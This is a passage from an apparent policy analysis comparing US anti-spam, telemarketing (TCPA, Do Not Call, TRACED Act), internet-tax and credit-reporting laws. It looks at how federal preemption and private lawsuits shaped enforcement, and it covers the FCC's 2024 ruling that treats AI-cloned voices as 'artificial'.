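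Courts accepted part of Ford's argument. They have let people sue under state law, but federal appeals courts ruled in 2006 and 2009 that the exception protects laws against real deception, not penalties for technical errors in an email's routing information. The plaintiff in the 2009 case, James Gordon, had collected spam and lived on the proceeds of lawsuits over it. The Ninth Circuit rejected his claims under Washington State's law and ruled that he was not the kind of internet provider that can sue under CAN-SPAM. The result was sensible on those facts, but it made lawsuits harder for small providers with genuine complaints.

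### What the studies measured

Congress asked for an assessment of the law within two years, and the FTC's *Effectiveness and Enforcement of the CAN-SPAM Act* (2005) was favorable. FTC staff interviewed people from 65 organizations and ordered nine internet providers, which together had over 60 percent of consumer email accounts, to hand over data. The FTC concluded that honest marketers had adopted the Act's rules as good practice and that the government and providers had gained a useful tool for lawsuits, having brought more than 50 cases by then. It recommended no change to the Act.

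The FTC was judging a law it enforced, and its best evidence concerned large companies with reputations to protect. Its staff signed up for email from 100 leading online retailers and then tried to opt out. All 100 offered a way to do so, and 89 percent stopped sending mail. That is good compliance, but about one in nine ignored a simple legal duty after the FTC had begun enforcing it.

Compliance was much worse for spam in the ordinary sense. Smith reports an estimate by MX Logic, a filtering company, that 97 percent of unsolicited commercial email in 2004 broke the law. Kigerl's *CAN SPAM Act* (2009) reviews a study in which Grimes checked messages by hand. Of 1,133 advertisements received in June 2004, 14.3 percent had an informative subject line, a postal address and a working opt-out. Of 801 received in the autumn of 2006, only 5.7 percent did.

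Those figures overstate lawbreaking somewhat. The Act bans misleading subject lines, whereas Grimes failed any message whose subject line did not reveal what it was selling. The 2006 messages also came from two of the five accounts used in 2004. But the subject-line test does not explain the decline, because the share of messages with a working opt-out fell from 35.5 to 11.5 percent. The study had no messages from before 2004, so it could not show whether the law had changed anything.

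Kigerl tried to fill that gap with 2,071,965 spam messages sent between February 1998 and December 2008 to addresses that their owner had set up as bait for spammers. He grouped the messages by month and looked for a break in the trend when the Act took effect. He found no observable effect on the amount of spam or on the number of messages from American computers. He also tested compliance with three legal requirements, and found that it did not change for two and fell for the third.

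A program judged compliance by looking for keywords. It counted a message as offering an opt-out if it contained a word such as "unsubscribe", even if the link was dead. It counted a subject line as accurate if any uncommon word in it also appeared in the message. When Kigerl compared the program with a human reader, they agreed well on opt-outs but poorly on subject lines, with a score of 0.29 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The finding on volume is more reliable because it does not depend on these measures. However, the number of messages that reach a set of bait addresses depends partly on how widely spammers have traded those addresses.

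The FTC and Kigerl were mostly studying different senders. The FTC sampled leading online stores, which excluded criminals selling fake pills, while Kigerl used bait accounts, which rarely receive email from retailers that ask customers for their addresses. Together, the studies suggest that CAN-SPAM shaped how companies willing to obey it sent email, but did little about other senders.

Kigerl later found a more hopeful result. *Evaluation of the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2014) extended the data to 5,490,905 messages through November 2013 and compared 17 measures of spam with 11 measures of enforcement, public opinion and attention. *Spammers should be given prison sentences under the CAN SPAM Act* (Kigerl, 2015) summarized the results. Months with more trials and convictions of spammers were followed by months with less spam, and more days in custody also predicted less spam. Fines made no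 difference. News stories about arrests predicted more spam, and Kigerl suggested this may be because most of those arrested spent little time in custody.

The result is plausible, since spammers who expect to keep most of their money may well fear prison more than fines, but it is still a correlation. Comparing 17 measures with 11 others allows 187 pairings, and chance alone would make about nine of them look significant at the usual 5 percent level. A few large events could also distort the trend. In November 2008, for example, two network companies, without a court order, disconnected McColo, a California firm that hosted the control systems for several networks of hijacked computers. Spam fell by more than half worldwide and took months to recover.

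### Filters and forged mail

The basic protocol for sending email requires an accurate address for the recipient but not for the sender. A spammer can therefore write any name in the "from" line, much as anyone can write a false return address on an envelope. In 2005 the FTC cited estimates that spammers sent 60 to 80 percent of spam through home computers they had hijacked without the owners' knowledge. An investigator who traced such a message would find the infected computer, and the person controlling it might live in a country whose courts would not enforce American email law.

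Even successful plaintiffs had trouble getting paid. Microsoft had reportedly won $620 million in judgments against spammers by early 2005 but had collected $500,000, according to Smith. The FTC identified the same obstacles when it studied whether to pay rewards to informants: finding the spammer, proving responsibility and then collecting the money.

Filtering requires none of these three steps. Some providers told the FTC that they refused more than 80 percent of incoming mail at connection because it clearly came from spammers. To test the rest of the filtering process, FTC staff posted new email addresses on public websites and waited for spam. One free email service blocked 86 percent of it and another 95 percent. Providers also slowed spam at its source by limiting how much mail each subscriber could send.

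CAN-SPAM contributed something to this by expressly leaving providers free to refuse mail and by requiring accurate sender information, which makes a company easier to block. But Matthew Bishop, a computer scientist the FTC hired to assess the Act, noted in *Spam and the CAN-SPAM Act* that it helps people block unwanted mail only if the sender complies. Section 230 arguably helped more, because it protects a provider that wrongly blocks someone's mail. In 2023, a federal judge relied partly on it to dismiss the Republican National Committee's complaint that Gmail had sent the committee's fundraising messages to spam folders.

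### Powers the FTC did not use

CAN-SPAM authorizes the FTC to create a national do-not-email registry, which would have let people refuse all commercial email at once instead of one sender at a time. But the Act only required the FTC to produce a plan for the registry and explain any concerns. The FTC's chairman, Timothy Muris, had already said that if such a registry existed, he would advise people not to "waste the time and effort to sign up."

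In June 2004 the FTC decided against a national do-not-email registry. It concluded that spammers would use the registry to find out which addresses were real, and that it could not catch them without a way to prove who had sent a message. The staff considered several safeguards, including scrambled addresses and planted decoys, and found none good enough. The FTC said it would first encourage the industry to adopt authentication, which checks that a message comes from the domain it names. If no standard emerged, it would consider imposing one. If authentication and enforcement then failed to reduce spam, it would reconsider the registry.

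That was a reasonable decision in 2004. Authentication has since become common, but the FTC has not created a registry, though the U.S. Code still allows it to. A leaked list would still be dangerous. But honest companies would probably obey a registry, and they are the only senders the existing opt-out rule controls.

In 2005, the FTC also advised against requiring "ADV" in subject lines. It argued that spammers who break the law would ignore the rule, while filters would remove the labeled messages of marketers who followed it. The FTC considered this filtering a drawback, though many recipients would have welcomed it.

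The FTC asked Congress for one change, an expansion of its own powers to work across borders. In December 2006 Congress passed the US SAFE WEB Act, which lets the FTC share evidence with foreign agencies and investigate on their behalf but adds no duties for senders. The law had an expiry date, which Congress has extended twice, most recently to September 2027.

In 2008 the FTC issued a rule that forbids companies from charging for an opt-out or demanding more than an email address and a visit to a single web page. The rule also lets advertisers use a post office box as their address. The FTC had proposed cutting the deadline for honoring a request from ten business days to three, but kept it at ten. After a review that began in 2017, the FTC decided in 2019 to leave the rule unchanged.

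Penalties have stayed low. ValueClick, an online advertising company, paid $2.9 million in 2008 over deceptive offers and emails. The security-camera company Verkada agreed in 2024 to pay a record $2.95 million. The FTC had accused it of ignoring opt-outs and omitting unsubscribe links and addresses in a campaign of about 30 million emails, so the penalty came to about ten cents a message. Epic Games paid more than ninety times Verkada's penalty for breaking the children's privacy rule.

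### Gmail and Yahoo write their own rules

Mailbox providers set the strictest rules that most American marketers now face. Since February 2024, Google has required anyone who sends more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail accounts to authenticate their mail, let recipients unsubscribe from marketing messages with one click, and honor those requests within two days. Yahoo adopted similar rules at the same time, and Microsoft followed with authentication requirements in 2025.

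Google also requires senders to keep spam complaints below 0.3 percent. If all million recipients used Gmail, the vitamin company in the earlier example would break that rule once 3,000 of them reported its message as spam. CAN-SPAM would still permit the mailing, but much of it might never arrive. The complaint limit therefore discourages unsolicited mail more effectively than the statute does, without requiring anyone to prove consent.

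Google reported that unauthenticated messages to Gmail users fell by 65 percent in 2024. The figure does not show how many of the missing messages were spam, since legitimate newsletters and forged bank notices can both lack authentication. Gmail's authentication rules, like YouTube's Content ID, are a private arrangement, and a small sender whose mail disappears has no legal right to an explanation or an appeal.

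### Lawsuits over subject lines

States have meanwhile used the one opening Congress left them. Washington State's law forbids false or misleading information in the subject line of a commercial email and lets each recipient sue for at least $500. In April 2025 the state's supreme court ruled 5 to 4 against Old Navy, which had allegedly sent emails falsely announcing that a sale was about to end. The court rejected the company's argument that the law covered only subject lines that hid that the message was an advertisement, and held that it covers any false or misleading subject line.

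A retailer that sends one false "last day" email to 100,000 people in Washington could now owe $50 million. Plaintiffs have sued dozens of retailers on this theory. They have brought similar cases under California's ban on deceptive email, which CAN-SPAM left in place. Crowell & Moring's *Report as Spam?* (2025) warned clients that plaintiffs in these cases were seeking $1,000 for each message and arguing that companies are liable even without intent.

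Retailers reply that CAN-SPAM displaces these claims. The 2009 ruling against Gordon gives them some support, because it limited the exception to real deception. But a false deadline is designed to rush people into buying, so it looks much more like deception than a technical fault in routing data does.

The combined result is odd because a customer who asked for Old Navy's emails can sue over an exaggerated deadline, but a person who never asked for the vitamin company's email cannot sue if it is honest. Congress wanted to spare marketers from varying state rules and private lawsuits. It stopped states from requiring consent, but the exception has exposed ordinary retailers to larger damages than California's opt-in law would have imposed for a single mailing.

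### Opt-in laws in Europe and Canada

Starting October 31, 2003, the European Union required consent for marketing email, with an exception much like California's for existing customers. Each member country had to pass its own law, and several were late. European officials complained that the American opt-out rule undercut theirs, since more spam came from the United States than from any other country.

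Comparisons between countries only weakly support opt-in. The security company Sophos traced 35.7 percent of the world's spam to the United States in April 2005, against 3.2 percent for France and 1.2 percent for Germany. But South Korea ranked second, at 25 percent, and such rankings include spam sent from hijacked computers, whose owners never chose to send it.

The Netherlands offers better evidence on opt-in laws. The European Commission reported in 2006 that the Dutch regulator had cut domestic spam by 85 percent with five full-time staff and €570,000 in equipment. The Commission estimated that spam still made up more than half of the email sent to Europeans. An opt-in law seems to reduce spam from domestic senders if an agency enforces it, but to do little about spam from abroad.

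Canada's law, in force since July 2014, requires consent and allows penalties of up to C$10 million per violation for companies. Cloudmark, an email security company, reported that spam sent from Canada fell by 37 percent afterwards and that Canadians received 29 percent less email of all kinds. The 29 percent drop probably includes newsletters and notices that people wanted but that organizations stopped sending because they were unsure whether they had consent. Cloudmark had no comparison group, so other causes may explain part of both declines.

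The Canadian law would also have let recipients sue from July 2017, but the government suspended that provision a few weeks beforehand after businesses objected. Canada thus adopted the strict consent rule that Congress had rejected, but without the private lawsuits that California had combined with it.

### The three questions applied to email

CAN-SPAM has become only slightly stronger. Congress gave the FTC better tools for cases abroad, and the FTC made opting out somewhat easier in 2008. Neither has required consent or let recipients sue, and the FTC has not used its largest power, the registry.

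A weak rule became the lasting default, and the evidence is clearer here than for the three earlier laws. California had already enacted a stricter rule, and Congress displaced it days before it was to take effect. Nearly 23 years later, a company can still email strangers until they object. California's law might have failed for other reasons. A Maryland judge struck down that state's spam law in 2004 for regulating commerce outside its borders, and a similar challenge to California's was likely. Even if California's law had survived, it would not have stopped forged mail, but it would have protected Californians from unwanted mail sent by companies that a court could reach.

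CAN-SPAM also blocks state laws that would require senders to get consent, honor opt-outs faster or label commercial email, so no state can test whether these requirements work. States can still prohibit deception in commercial email, and Washington's recent cases show that this power has real force.

There is much less evidence of political blocking. Burns called the Act a "great first step" a year after it took effect, but Congress never passed a comparable second law on email. However, the pressure to act was also falling. The Pew Internet & American Life Project found that the share of email users annoyed by spam dropped from 77 percent in early 2004 to 67 percent a year later. Better filters are the most likely reason, and they would probably have weakened the case for a new law even without the Act.

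## Telephone marketing law (1991 to now): a statute that was tightened

Twelve years before CAN-SPAM, Congress addressed much the same nuisance on the telephone network with the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 (TCPA), which restricts automated calls, junk faxes and sales calls. As with spam, the states had acted first, and more than half had telephone marketing laws by 1991. Congress wrote the TCPA to stop telemarketers from escaping those laws by calling from another state, whereas CAN-SPAM displaced the strictest state laws.

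Both chambers passed the TCPA without a recorded vote, although President George H. W. Bush's administration had opposed it. Bush signed it that December because, he said, it gave the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telephone companies, enough discretion to protect legitimate businesses.

### Consent first, and a price for each call

The law, now in the U.S. Code with its later amendments as *Restrictions on use of telephone equipment*, requires a company to get "prior express consent" before calling a cell phone with an "automatic telephone dialing system" (an autodialer) or an "artificial or prerecorded voice". A company also needs consent to play a recorded message on a home line. Emergency calls are exempt, and the FCC can exempt some others. In 1991 a salesperson who dialed a home number by hand did not need consent.

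Congress banned unsolicited fax advertisements because the recipient paid for the paper. In *Spam Policy and the Myth of the Ungovernable Internet*, Coyne (2026) points out that courts upheld the ban because the government could stop advertisers from shifting their costs to consumers, and asks whether the same argument would have supported a ban on email spam. It might have, though email providers bear most of the cost of spam, and recipients notice that cost less than they notice running out of fax paper. In 2005, Congress loosened the fax ban to let companies fax existing customers until those customers object.

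Anyone who receives an illegal automated call or fax can sue for $500 or the actual loss, whichever is greater. A court can triple the award if the caller broke the law willfully or knowingly. State attorneys general can sue for the same amounts. The vitamin company that emailed a million Californians owes nothing for the email, but if it had sent them a recorded sales call without consent, it would owe at least $500 million, and up to $1.5 billion if it broke the law knowingly.

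The right to sue grew stronger over time. The statute lets people sue in "an appropriate court" of a state. In 1997 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, ordered the dismissal of a junk fax case because it belonged in state court. In 2012 the Supreme Court held in *Mims v. Arrow Financial Services* that federal courts could hear these cases too, which made large class actions easier to bring.

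In the TCPA, Congress also ordered the FCC to write rules and preserved state laws that impose "more restrictive intrastate requirements" on faxes, autodialers, recorded messages and sales calls. States can therefore regulate calls within their borders more strictly than federal law does. The FCC said in 2003 that federal law would almost certainly override stricter state rules on calls from other states, but courts have not settled the question.

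### The Do Not Call registry

The 1991 law allowed, but did not require, the FCC to create a national list of people who did not want sales calls. In 1992 the FCC declined, partly because of the cost. It told each company to keep its own list, so a person had to object to one caller at a time, as recipients of marketing email still do.

By 2003 more than two dozen states had started their own do-not-call lists. That year the FTC created a national registry under a separate 1994 telemarketing law. The FCC then used its TCPA powers to extend the registry to industries that the FTC cannot regulate, such as banks and airlines.

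Telemarketers sued to block the national Do Not Call Registry, and in September 2003 a federal judge in Oklahoma ruled that the FTC had no authority to run it. Two days later Congress voted to grant that authority, 412 to 8 in the House and 95 to 0 in the Senate. The same day, a judge in Denver held that the registry violated the First Amendment because it blocked commercial callers but not charities.

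The Tenth Circuit, the appeals court that covers Colorado, reversed the Denver ruling in 2004. As Ford explains, the court held that the registry advanced the government's interest in protecting personal privacy, relying partly on a 1970 decision that upheld a homeowner's right to refuse mail. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

Congress probably moved so fast because people had already registered about 50 million numbers. Less than three months later, it gave the FTC power to create a similar registry for email, which the FTC has never used. The FTC had better reasons for caution with email than with phone calls, because in 2003 most telemarketers were real companies that investigators could find, while most spammers hid.

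The registry worked well against those companies. In a Harris poll in early 2004, 92 percent of people who had signed up reported fewer sales calls. The poll relied on memory, but forgetfulness is unlikely to explain a change that large. According to the FTC's *National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), the registry held 258.5 million numbers in September 2025. Telemarketers must remove newly listed numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days. A person whom the same company calls illegally more than once in a year can sue for up to $500 a call, but the company has a defense if it took reasonable care to prevent such calls.

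### The TRACED Act

In the 2000s and 2010s, internet calling let callers abroad place millions of calls for very little money and make caller ID display a false local number, a practice known as spoofing. Congress banned spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm in 2010, and in 2018 it extended the ban to text messages and to callers outside the country.

In December 2019 Congress passed the Telephone Robocall Abuse Criminal Enforcement and Deterrence (TRACED) Act, which cleared the House 417 to 3. The act let the FCC fine illegal robocallers without warning them first, add up to $10,000 to the penalty for an intentional violation, and bring intentional cases up to four years after the call rather than one year.

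The act also requires phone companies, which are much easier to find than robocallers, to authenticate calls made over internet-based networks. The company where a call starts attaches a digital signature indicating its confidence that the caller has the right to use the number, and the company that delivers the call checks the signature. Large carriers had to do this by mid-2021. The FCC also requires phone companies to file their robocall prevention plans in a public database, and other companies must refuse calls from any company not listed there. Gmail and Yahoo, rather than a statute, set comparable rules for bulk email.

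### The ruling on AI voices

Two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary in January 2024, thousands of voters received calls that used a clone of President Joe Biden's voice to urge them not to vote. On February 8 the FCC ruled unanimously that a voice generated by AI is an "artificial" voice under the TCPA. A company therefore needs the recipient's consent before using such a voice to call a cell phone, and a recipient who never consented can sue.

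The ruling came too late to apply to the New Hampshire calls. The FCC instead fined the political consultant behind them $6 million under the spoofing ban. Lingo Telecom, the company that had carried the calls and vouched for the false number, paid $1 million to settle claims that it had broken the authentication rules.

The FCC needed only a few weeks to apply the statute to AI-generated voices, which nobody in Congress had in mind in 1991, because "artificial" describes what the listener hears, not how a machine produces the sound. In the same statute, Congress defined the autodialer by how it worked, and that definition aged much worse.

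### What defendants say about the lawsuits

Businesses have long argued that damages of $500 a call reward lawyers and professional plaintiffs more than annoyed consumers. Some cases support them. Melody Stoops bought at least 35 cell phones to receive calls she could sue over, and a federal judge dismissed her case against Wells Fargo in 2016. When Capital One settled a class action for $75.5 million, people who filed claims received about $35 each and the lawyers received more than $15 million. In 2019 a jury found that ViSalus, a seller of weight-loss products, had made 1,850,440 illegal calls. At $500 a call, the damages came to $925 million. The Ninth Circuit later told the trial court to consider whether so large an award was unconstitutional.

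Stoops lost, which suggests that judges can deal with the crudest abuse. The ViSalus award is harder to defend, since the damages bore little relation to anyone's loss. But a lawsuit that ends in $35 payments can still be useful, because the prospect of a $75.5 million settlement gives companies a reason to check for consent before they call. A cap like the one in California's email law would have preserved some of that incentive while preventing awards too large for companies to pay.

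### Three rulings that narrowed the law or the FCC's power

The autodialer dispute reached the Supreme Court through Noah Duguid, who received texts from Facebook about attempts to log in to an account linked to his number. He had never had a Facebook account and could not get the messages to stop, according to Justia's *Facebook, Inc. v. Duguid* (2021). The statute defines an autodialer as equipment that can store or produce numbers "using a random or sequential number generator", but Facebook was texting a number from its own records.

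In April 2021 all nine justices sided with Facebook. Justice Sonia Sotomayor reasoned that Duguid's broader reading would cover nearly every modern cell phone and could make ordinary owners liable for using speed dial, Courthouse News reported. She responded to the argument that random dialing was out of date by writing that the Court "cannot rewrite the TCPA to update it for modern technology", as quoted by the law firm Severson.

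As marketers moved from random numbers to stored lists, a rule about random numbers covered less and less of what they did, which is a clear case of drift. Recorded and artificial voices still require consent, and the registry still applies, but a company that texts people from a list generally no longer needs consent under the autodialer rule.

Florida responded within three months. Its law, in force from July 2021, required consent for sales calls and texts sent with automated systems that select or dial numbers, including from a stored list, and let recipients sue for $500. Oklahoma passed a similar statute in 2022. Plaintiffs filed so many cases under Florida's law that the state narrowed it in 2023. The TCPA's clause on state law allowed states to pass these laws and later correct them. States could not have filled a gap in CAN-SPAM's rules on consent in the same way.

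The second ruling concerned comparison-shopping websites. Jessica Rosenworcel, then the FCC's chair, said that a shopper who gives one business her number can, with a single click, let it share the number with hundreds of others, according to MediaPost's *Court Strikes Down FCC Lead-Gen Restrictions*. In 2023 the FCC adopted a rule requiring a shopper's separate consent for each seller. Insurance marketers sued, and the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama, struck down the rule on January 24, 2025, just before it was to take effect.

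The court held that the rule conflicted with "the ordinary statutory meaning" of prior express consent, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Group Touts Major Victory Over FCC Rule* (2025). In ordinary English, a person can consent to calls from many companies at once. Debevoise's *The Eleventh Circuit Invalidates TCPA Rules* (2025) emphasizes that the court did so even though Congress had expressly given the FCC power to write rules. Attorneys general from more than half the states asked the full court to reconsider, according to Law360's *Insurance Marketing Coalition Limited v. FCC, et al*, but the FCC removed the rule from its books that July.

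The third ruling, *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson* (2025), weakened the authority of the FCC's interpretations of the statute. Seven federal appeals courts had required trial judges to follow them, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. The Supreme Court held 6 to 3 that trial judges must interpret the statute for themselves and give the agency's view only appropriate respect. Tifft (2025), in *After McLaughlin v. McKesson*, called the decision a "seismic shift" in TCPA litigation.

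Letting trial judges reject the FCC's reading of the statute can help consumers as well as defendants. Public Citizen's *McLaughlin Chiropractic Associates v. McKesson Corp* explains that the FCC had said the fax ban did not cover faxes sent to online services, and that a trial judge had followed that reading and left those recipients out of a class action. The recipients won the right to have a court consider the question afresh. But trial judges soon disagreed about whether the Do Not Call registry protects people from text messages, which the 1991 statute does not mention. A judge could also reject the FCC's ruling on AI voices, though the word "artificial" in the statute makes that unlikely.

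### Fifty billion calls a year

Americans received an estimated 45.9 billion robocalls in 2020, according to the call-blocking company YouMail (Fortune, 2021). Telecompetitor's *Robocall volume shows little sign of decreasing* put the total at 52.8 billion in 2024 and 52.5 billion in 2025, within the range of the previous few years. ConsumerAffairs (2026) reported 48.7 billion calls in the 12 months to July 2026, the lowest 12-month total since September 2022, although monthly calls had risen more than 15 percent since October 2025.

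YouMail's totals include calls that people want, such as appointment reminders. In July 2026 about half of the calls were telemarketing or suspected scams.

Complaints have fallen much further than calls. The FTC received 5.0 million complaints about unwanted calls in fiscal year 2021, 2.1 million in 2024 and 2.6 million in 2025. Robocall complaints fell from 3.4 million in 2021 to 1.6 million in 2025. Better blocking and warning labels on suspicious calls could explain some of that drop, but people may also have stopped bothering to report. The FTC does not verify the complaints, and their number is a poor measure of fraud. Megaw (2026), in *Oregon Pushes Robocall Crackdown After Americans Got 29.6 Billion Scam Calls*, reported that scam calls and texts cost Americans $2 billion in 2025.

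Fines have done little to stop the worst callers. In 2019 the *Wall Street Journal* found that the FCC had imposed $208 million in robocall fines since 2015 and collected $6,790. Microsoft also had trouble collecting its judgments against spammers.

Officials are therefore putting more pressure on phone companies. In September 2026 a coalition of states asked the FCC to make phone companies vet their customers more carefully (Nguyen, 2026, *Attorney General Rayfield Pushes FCC to Stop Phone Companies*). On November 19 the FCC voted to bar several Chinese telecom firms from direct access to American phone numbers, partly to prevent scam calls (Phillips, 2026, *Fed up with robocalls?*).

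### Two laws for one nuisance

Lawmakers and regulators have updated the TCPA far more than CAN-SPAM. Congress has strengthened it several times, agencies have created a national do-not-call registry and applied the law to AI voices, and states have kept passing their own laws. The weak 1992 rule, which made people object to one company at a time, lasted 11 years. The narrow definition of an autodialer is still in place after 35 years, and neither Congress nor the FCC has broadened it since *Duguid*.

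The law's design only partly explains why it was tightened. Calls interrupt people, while filters can hide junk email, so voters had more reason to keep complaining about calls. Phone companies were also used to federal regulation. But public anger could not have led to Florida's 2021 law if the TCPA had preempted it, or to the class actions if only officials could sue.

Those features let more people respond when marketers changed their methods, but they gave no one an effective way to punish a caller abroad who uses a false number and has no American assets to seize. Both the registry and CAN-SPAM's opt-out rule changed the behavior of companies with reputations and assets to protect, and both left the companies that run the networks to stop much of the fraud.

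## Preemption with an expiry date: internet taxes and credit reporting

CAN-SPAM permanently barred the states from requiring consent for marketing email, while the telephone law left them free to be stricter than Congress. Congress has sometimes taken a middle course and overridden the states only for a fixed number of years, as it did with credit reporting in 1996 and internet taxes in 1998. It later made both limits permanent. The credit industry had to accept new consumer rights in return, but internet providers took on no new duty.

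### A three-year ban on internet taxes

The Internet Tax Freedom Act, part of the same spending law as COPPA, barred states and cities from introducing taxes on internet access for three years from October 1998. A grandfather clause let thirteen states that already taxed access continue. The Act also banned discriminatory taxes, such as a higher rate on a book from a shop's website than on the same book from its shelves, but states could still charge ordinary sales tax on online purchases.

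Congress extended the ban eight times before making it permanent, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016). The Multistate Tax Commission's copy of the statute, *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023), gives the dates of the main amending laws.

| Signed | Ban extended to | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| November 28, 2001 | November 1, 2003 | Nothing |
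| December 3, 2004 | November 1, 2007 | Ban covers DSL, broadband over phone lines; states may tax internet phone calls |
| October 31, 2007 | November 1, 2014 | New definition of internet access; states that had dropped their taxes lose the exemption |
| September 2014 | December 11, 2014 | Nothing |
| December 16, 2014 | October 1, 2015 | Nothing |
| September 2015 | December 11, 2015 | Nothing |
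| December 2015 | December 22, 2015 | Nothing |
| December 2015 | October 1, 2016 | Nothing |
| February 24, 2016 | Permanent | Remaining state taxes must end by June 30, 2020 |

The ban lapsed for a few weeks in 2001 and for 13 months from November 2003, and Congress restored it both times. Phone companies gained most from the 2004 renewal. Some states had been taxing DSL because they classified it as a telecommunications service, not internet access, and Congress gave them until November 2005 to stop.

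The Tax Adviser (2015) recounts that Congress spent months before the 2007 renewal debating whether to extend the ban, make it permanent or let it end. In 2014 and 2015, Congress extended the ban five times by attaching extensions to spending bills, without a similar debate over the ban's future. One extension lasted 11 days. The extensions prolonged the ban for internet providers and gave the states nothing. In February 2016, the Senate voted 75 to 20 for a trade bill that also made the ban permanent, The Tax Adviser reported.

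The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Congress Should End* argued in 2014 for letting states tax internet access again. The think tank estimated that the federal ban could cost states and cities $6.5 billion a year, but that assumes they would all have applied their sales taxes to internet access. Several of the 13 states exempt from the ban had dropped their taxes voluntarily, and California passed its own ban in 1999. The seven states that still taxed access in 2014 collected $563 million a year. The actual national loss was probably well above that and well below $6.5 billion.

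Supporters credit the ban with helping the internet grow. *How Congress Can Foster a Digital Single Market in America*, from the technology policy think tank ITIF, argues that the ban removed a barrier when few Americans were online. *Learning from Internet Tax Freedom* (2025), from the technology trade group CCIA, cites an estimate that taxes raising prices by 2.5 percent would have meant about 5 million fewer broadband connections. From this it calculates that the ban benefited the economy by $48 billion in 2014.

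That calculation multiplies one study's estimate by the results of several others, which compounds their errors. Even if it is right, the lost connections are 1 to 2 percent of the total, too few to explain much of broadband's spread from almost no households to more than 90 percent. The share of households online had already risen from 18 percent in 1997 to 26 percent in 1998. The 2004 renewal also ordered a GAO study, which in 2006 found only weak statistical evidence that taxing access affected whether households bought broadband.

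The Act nevertheless became a model for other technologies. According to the R Street Institute's *Love it or hate it, the AI moratorium will be back*, it gave the researcher Adam Thierer the idea for the moratorium on state AI laws he proposed in 2024. An opinion piece in The Washington Times (2024) praised the Act for stopping state action without requiring Congress to regulate. The Center for American Progress (2025) objected that the Act covered one well-defined activity, taxation, under explicit guidelines. This difference matters because a state that cannot tax internet access can raise the money some other way, but it may have no substitute for regulating a dangerous product.

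### The credit-reporting deadline

The Fair Credit Reporting Act of 1970 regulates the credit bureaus, which sell reports on how people borrow and repay. It mostly sets minimum standards, displacing only state laws that are inconsistent with it. In 1996 Congress added new federal duties and, in several areas, barred states from going further. Welborn (2003) lists these areas in *Fair Credit Reporting Act*, an overview for the Congressional Research Service. States could no longer add to the federal rules on how quickly a bureau must investigate a disputed entry, how long it may report a debt, or how banks must correct the information they supply. They also could not limit the sharing of customer data among companies with the same owner. A few older state laws, including one in Vermont on data sharing, survived.

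Congress set an expiry date only for the limits on the states. After January 1, 2004, a state could have passed a stricter law in any of these areas if the law said it was meant to supplement the federal Act. If Congress had done nothing, banks and credit bureaus would have kept all their federal duties but lost their protection against new state ones.

The industry began organizing early. In March 2003, more than 20 congressional staff members attended a symposium where TransUnion, one of the three big bureaus, had lenders describe what would happen if the limits expired, according to CU Times' *TransUnion says extension of FCRA federal exemption critical* (2003). Business groups feared that failure to renew would cut economic output by a percentage point, according to FreedomWorks' *Privacy Interests Debate Credit-Reporting Law*. That figure is hard to believe, since the expiry would not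 have changed anyone's duties until a state passed a new law. But Federal Reserve chairman Alan Greenspan also supported renewal.

At a U.S. House hearing in June 2003, Representative Bernie Sanders of Vermont asked that consumers get a free credit report every year from each of the three bureaus. Residents of Colorado, Georgia, Maryland, Massachusetts, New Jersey and Vermont already had that right, and Georgia residents could get two. The Treasury Department also proposed free annual reports, along with help for victims of identity theft, and the FTC supported the proposal.

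The approaching expiry led both chambers to reconsider the whole Act, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). In a floor speech reproduced in Vote Smart's *National Consumer Credit Reporting System Improvement Act of 2003*, a senator credited the December deadline for a series of hearings, where both banks and consumer groups testified, and for the consensus that followed.

President George W. Bush signed the *Fair and Accurate Credit Transactions Act of 2003*, or FACT Act, on December 4. It gave everyone free annual credit reports. It also let identity theft victims put fraud alerts on their files and have false debts blocked, required shops to shorten card numbers on receipts, and let people refuse marketing based on data shared among affiliated companies.

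In exchange, Congress made the 1996 limits on state law permanent and added new ones. States could no longer write their own rules on most of the subjects the FACT Act covered, including fraud alerts and free reports. Georgia kept its second free report, but no other state can now require one. The Federal Reserve Board and the FTC put the permanent preemption into effect on December 31, 2003, the day before the old limits would have expired. The free reports became available region by region and did not reach the East Coast until September 2005.

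Consumer Reports (2013) called the permanent extension "the biggest loss for consumers" in the law. Whether the exchange was a good one depends on what the states would have done after 2004, which nobody can know. People in the other 44 states got free reports that had cost up to $9 each, and gave up the possibility of stricter state laws. That possibility has since become more valuable. More than a dozen states have barred medical debts from credit reports, and in 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which now administers most of the Act, took the position that federal law overrides such rules.

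The deadline was probably not the only reason Congress passed these protections. Identity theft was a growing worry in 2003, and Congress might have passed some of them anyway. In 2018, after hackers stole the records of some 147 million people from Equifax, another of the three bureaus, Congress made it free to freeze a credit file. It did so without a deadline, though it again overrode state laws on the subject. But it took one of the largest data breaches in American history to produce the 2018 law, which was much narrower than the FACT Act.

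### A cybersecurity law on short renewals

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was written to expire after ten years. It encourages companies to share warnings about hacking, such as the address of a malicious website, with each other and with the government. The Act protects companies that do so from lawsuits and antitrust claims, and exempts the information from federal and state disclosure laws. Because the Act is mainly a safe harbor, its expiry would remove protection for companies but return little power to the states.

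Almost nobody wants the Act to end. The Trump administration's cybersecurity officials support a simple extension, and a House committee unanimously approved one through 2035 with some changes. Yet the Act expired on September 30, 2025. House Republicans had put a short renewal in a government funding bill, and Democrats opposed the bill because it did not extend health insurance tax credits (Engadget, *Congress let a key cybersecurity law expire this week*). The protections lapsed for six weeks, and again for three days from January 31, 2026 (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The February renewal also covered the first gap retroactively (Wiley, *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*).

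A separate dispute has prevented a longer renewal. Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, will support one only if it bars federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026) quoted Senator Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, calling Paul "the impediment". Peters accuses Paul of confusing the Act with the federal cybersecurity agency, also abbreviated CISA, which Paul blames for past pressure on the platforms.

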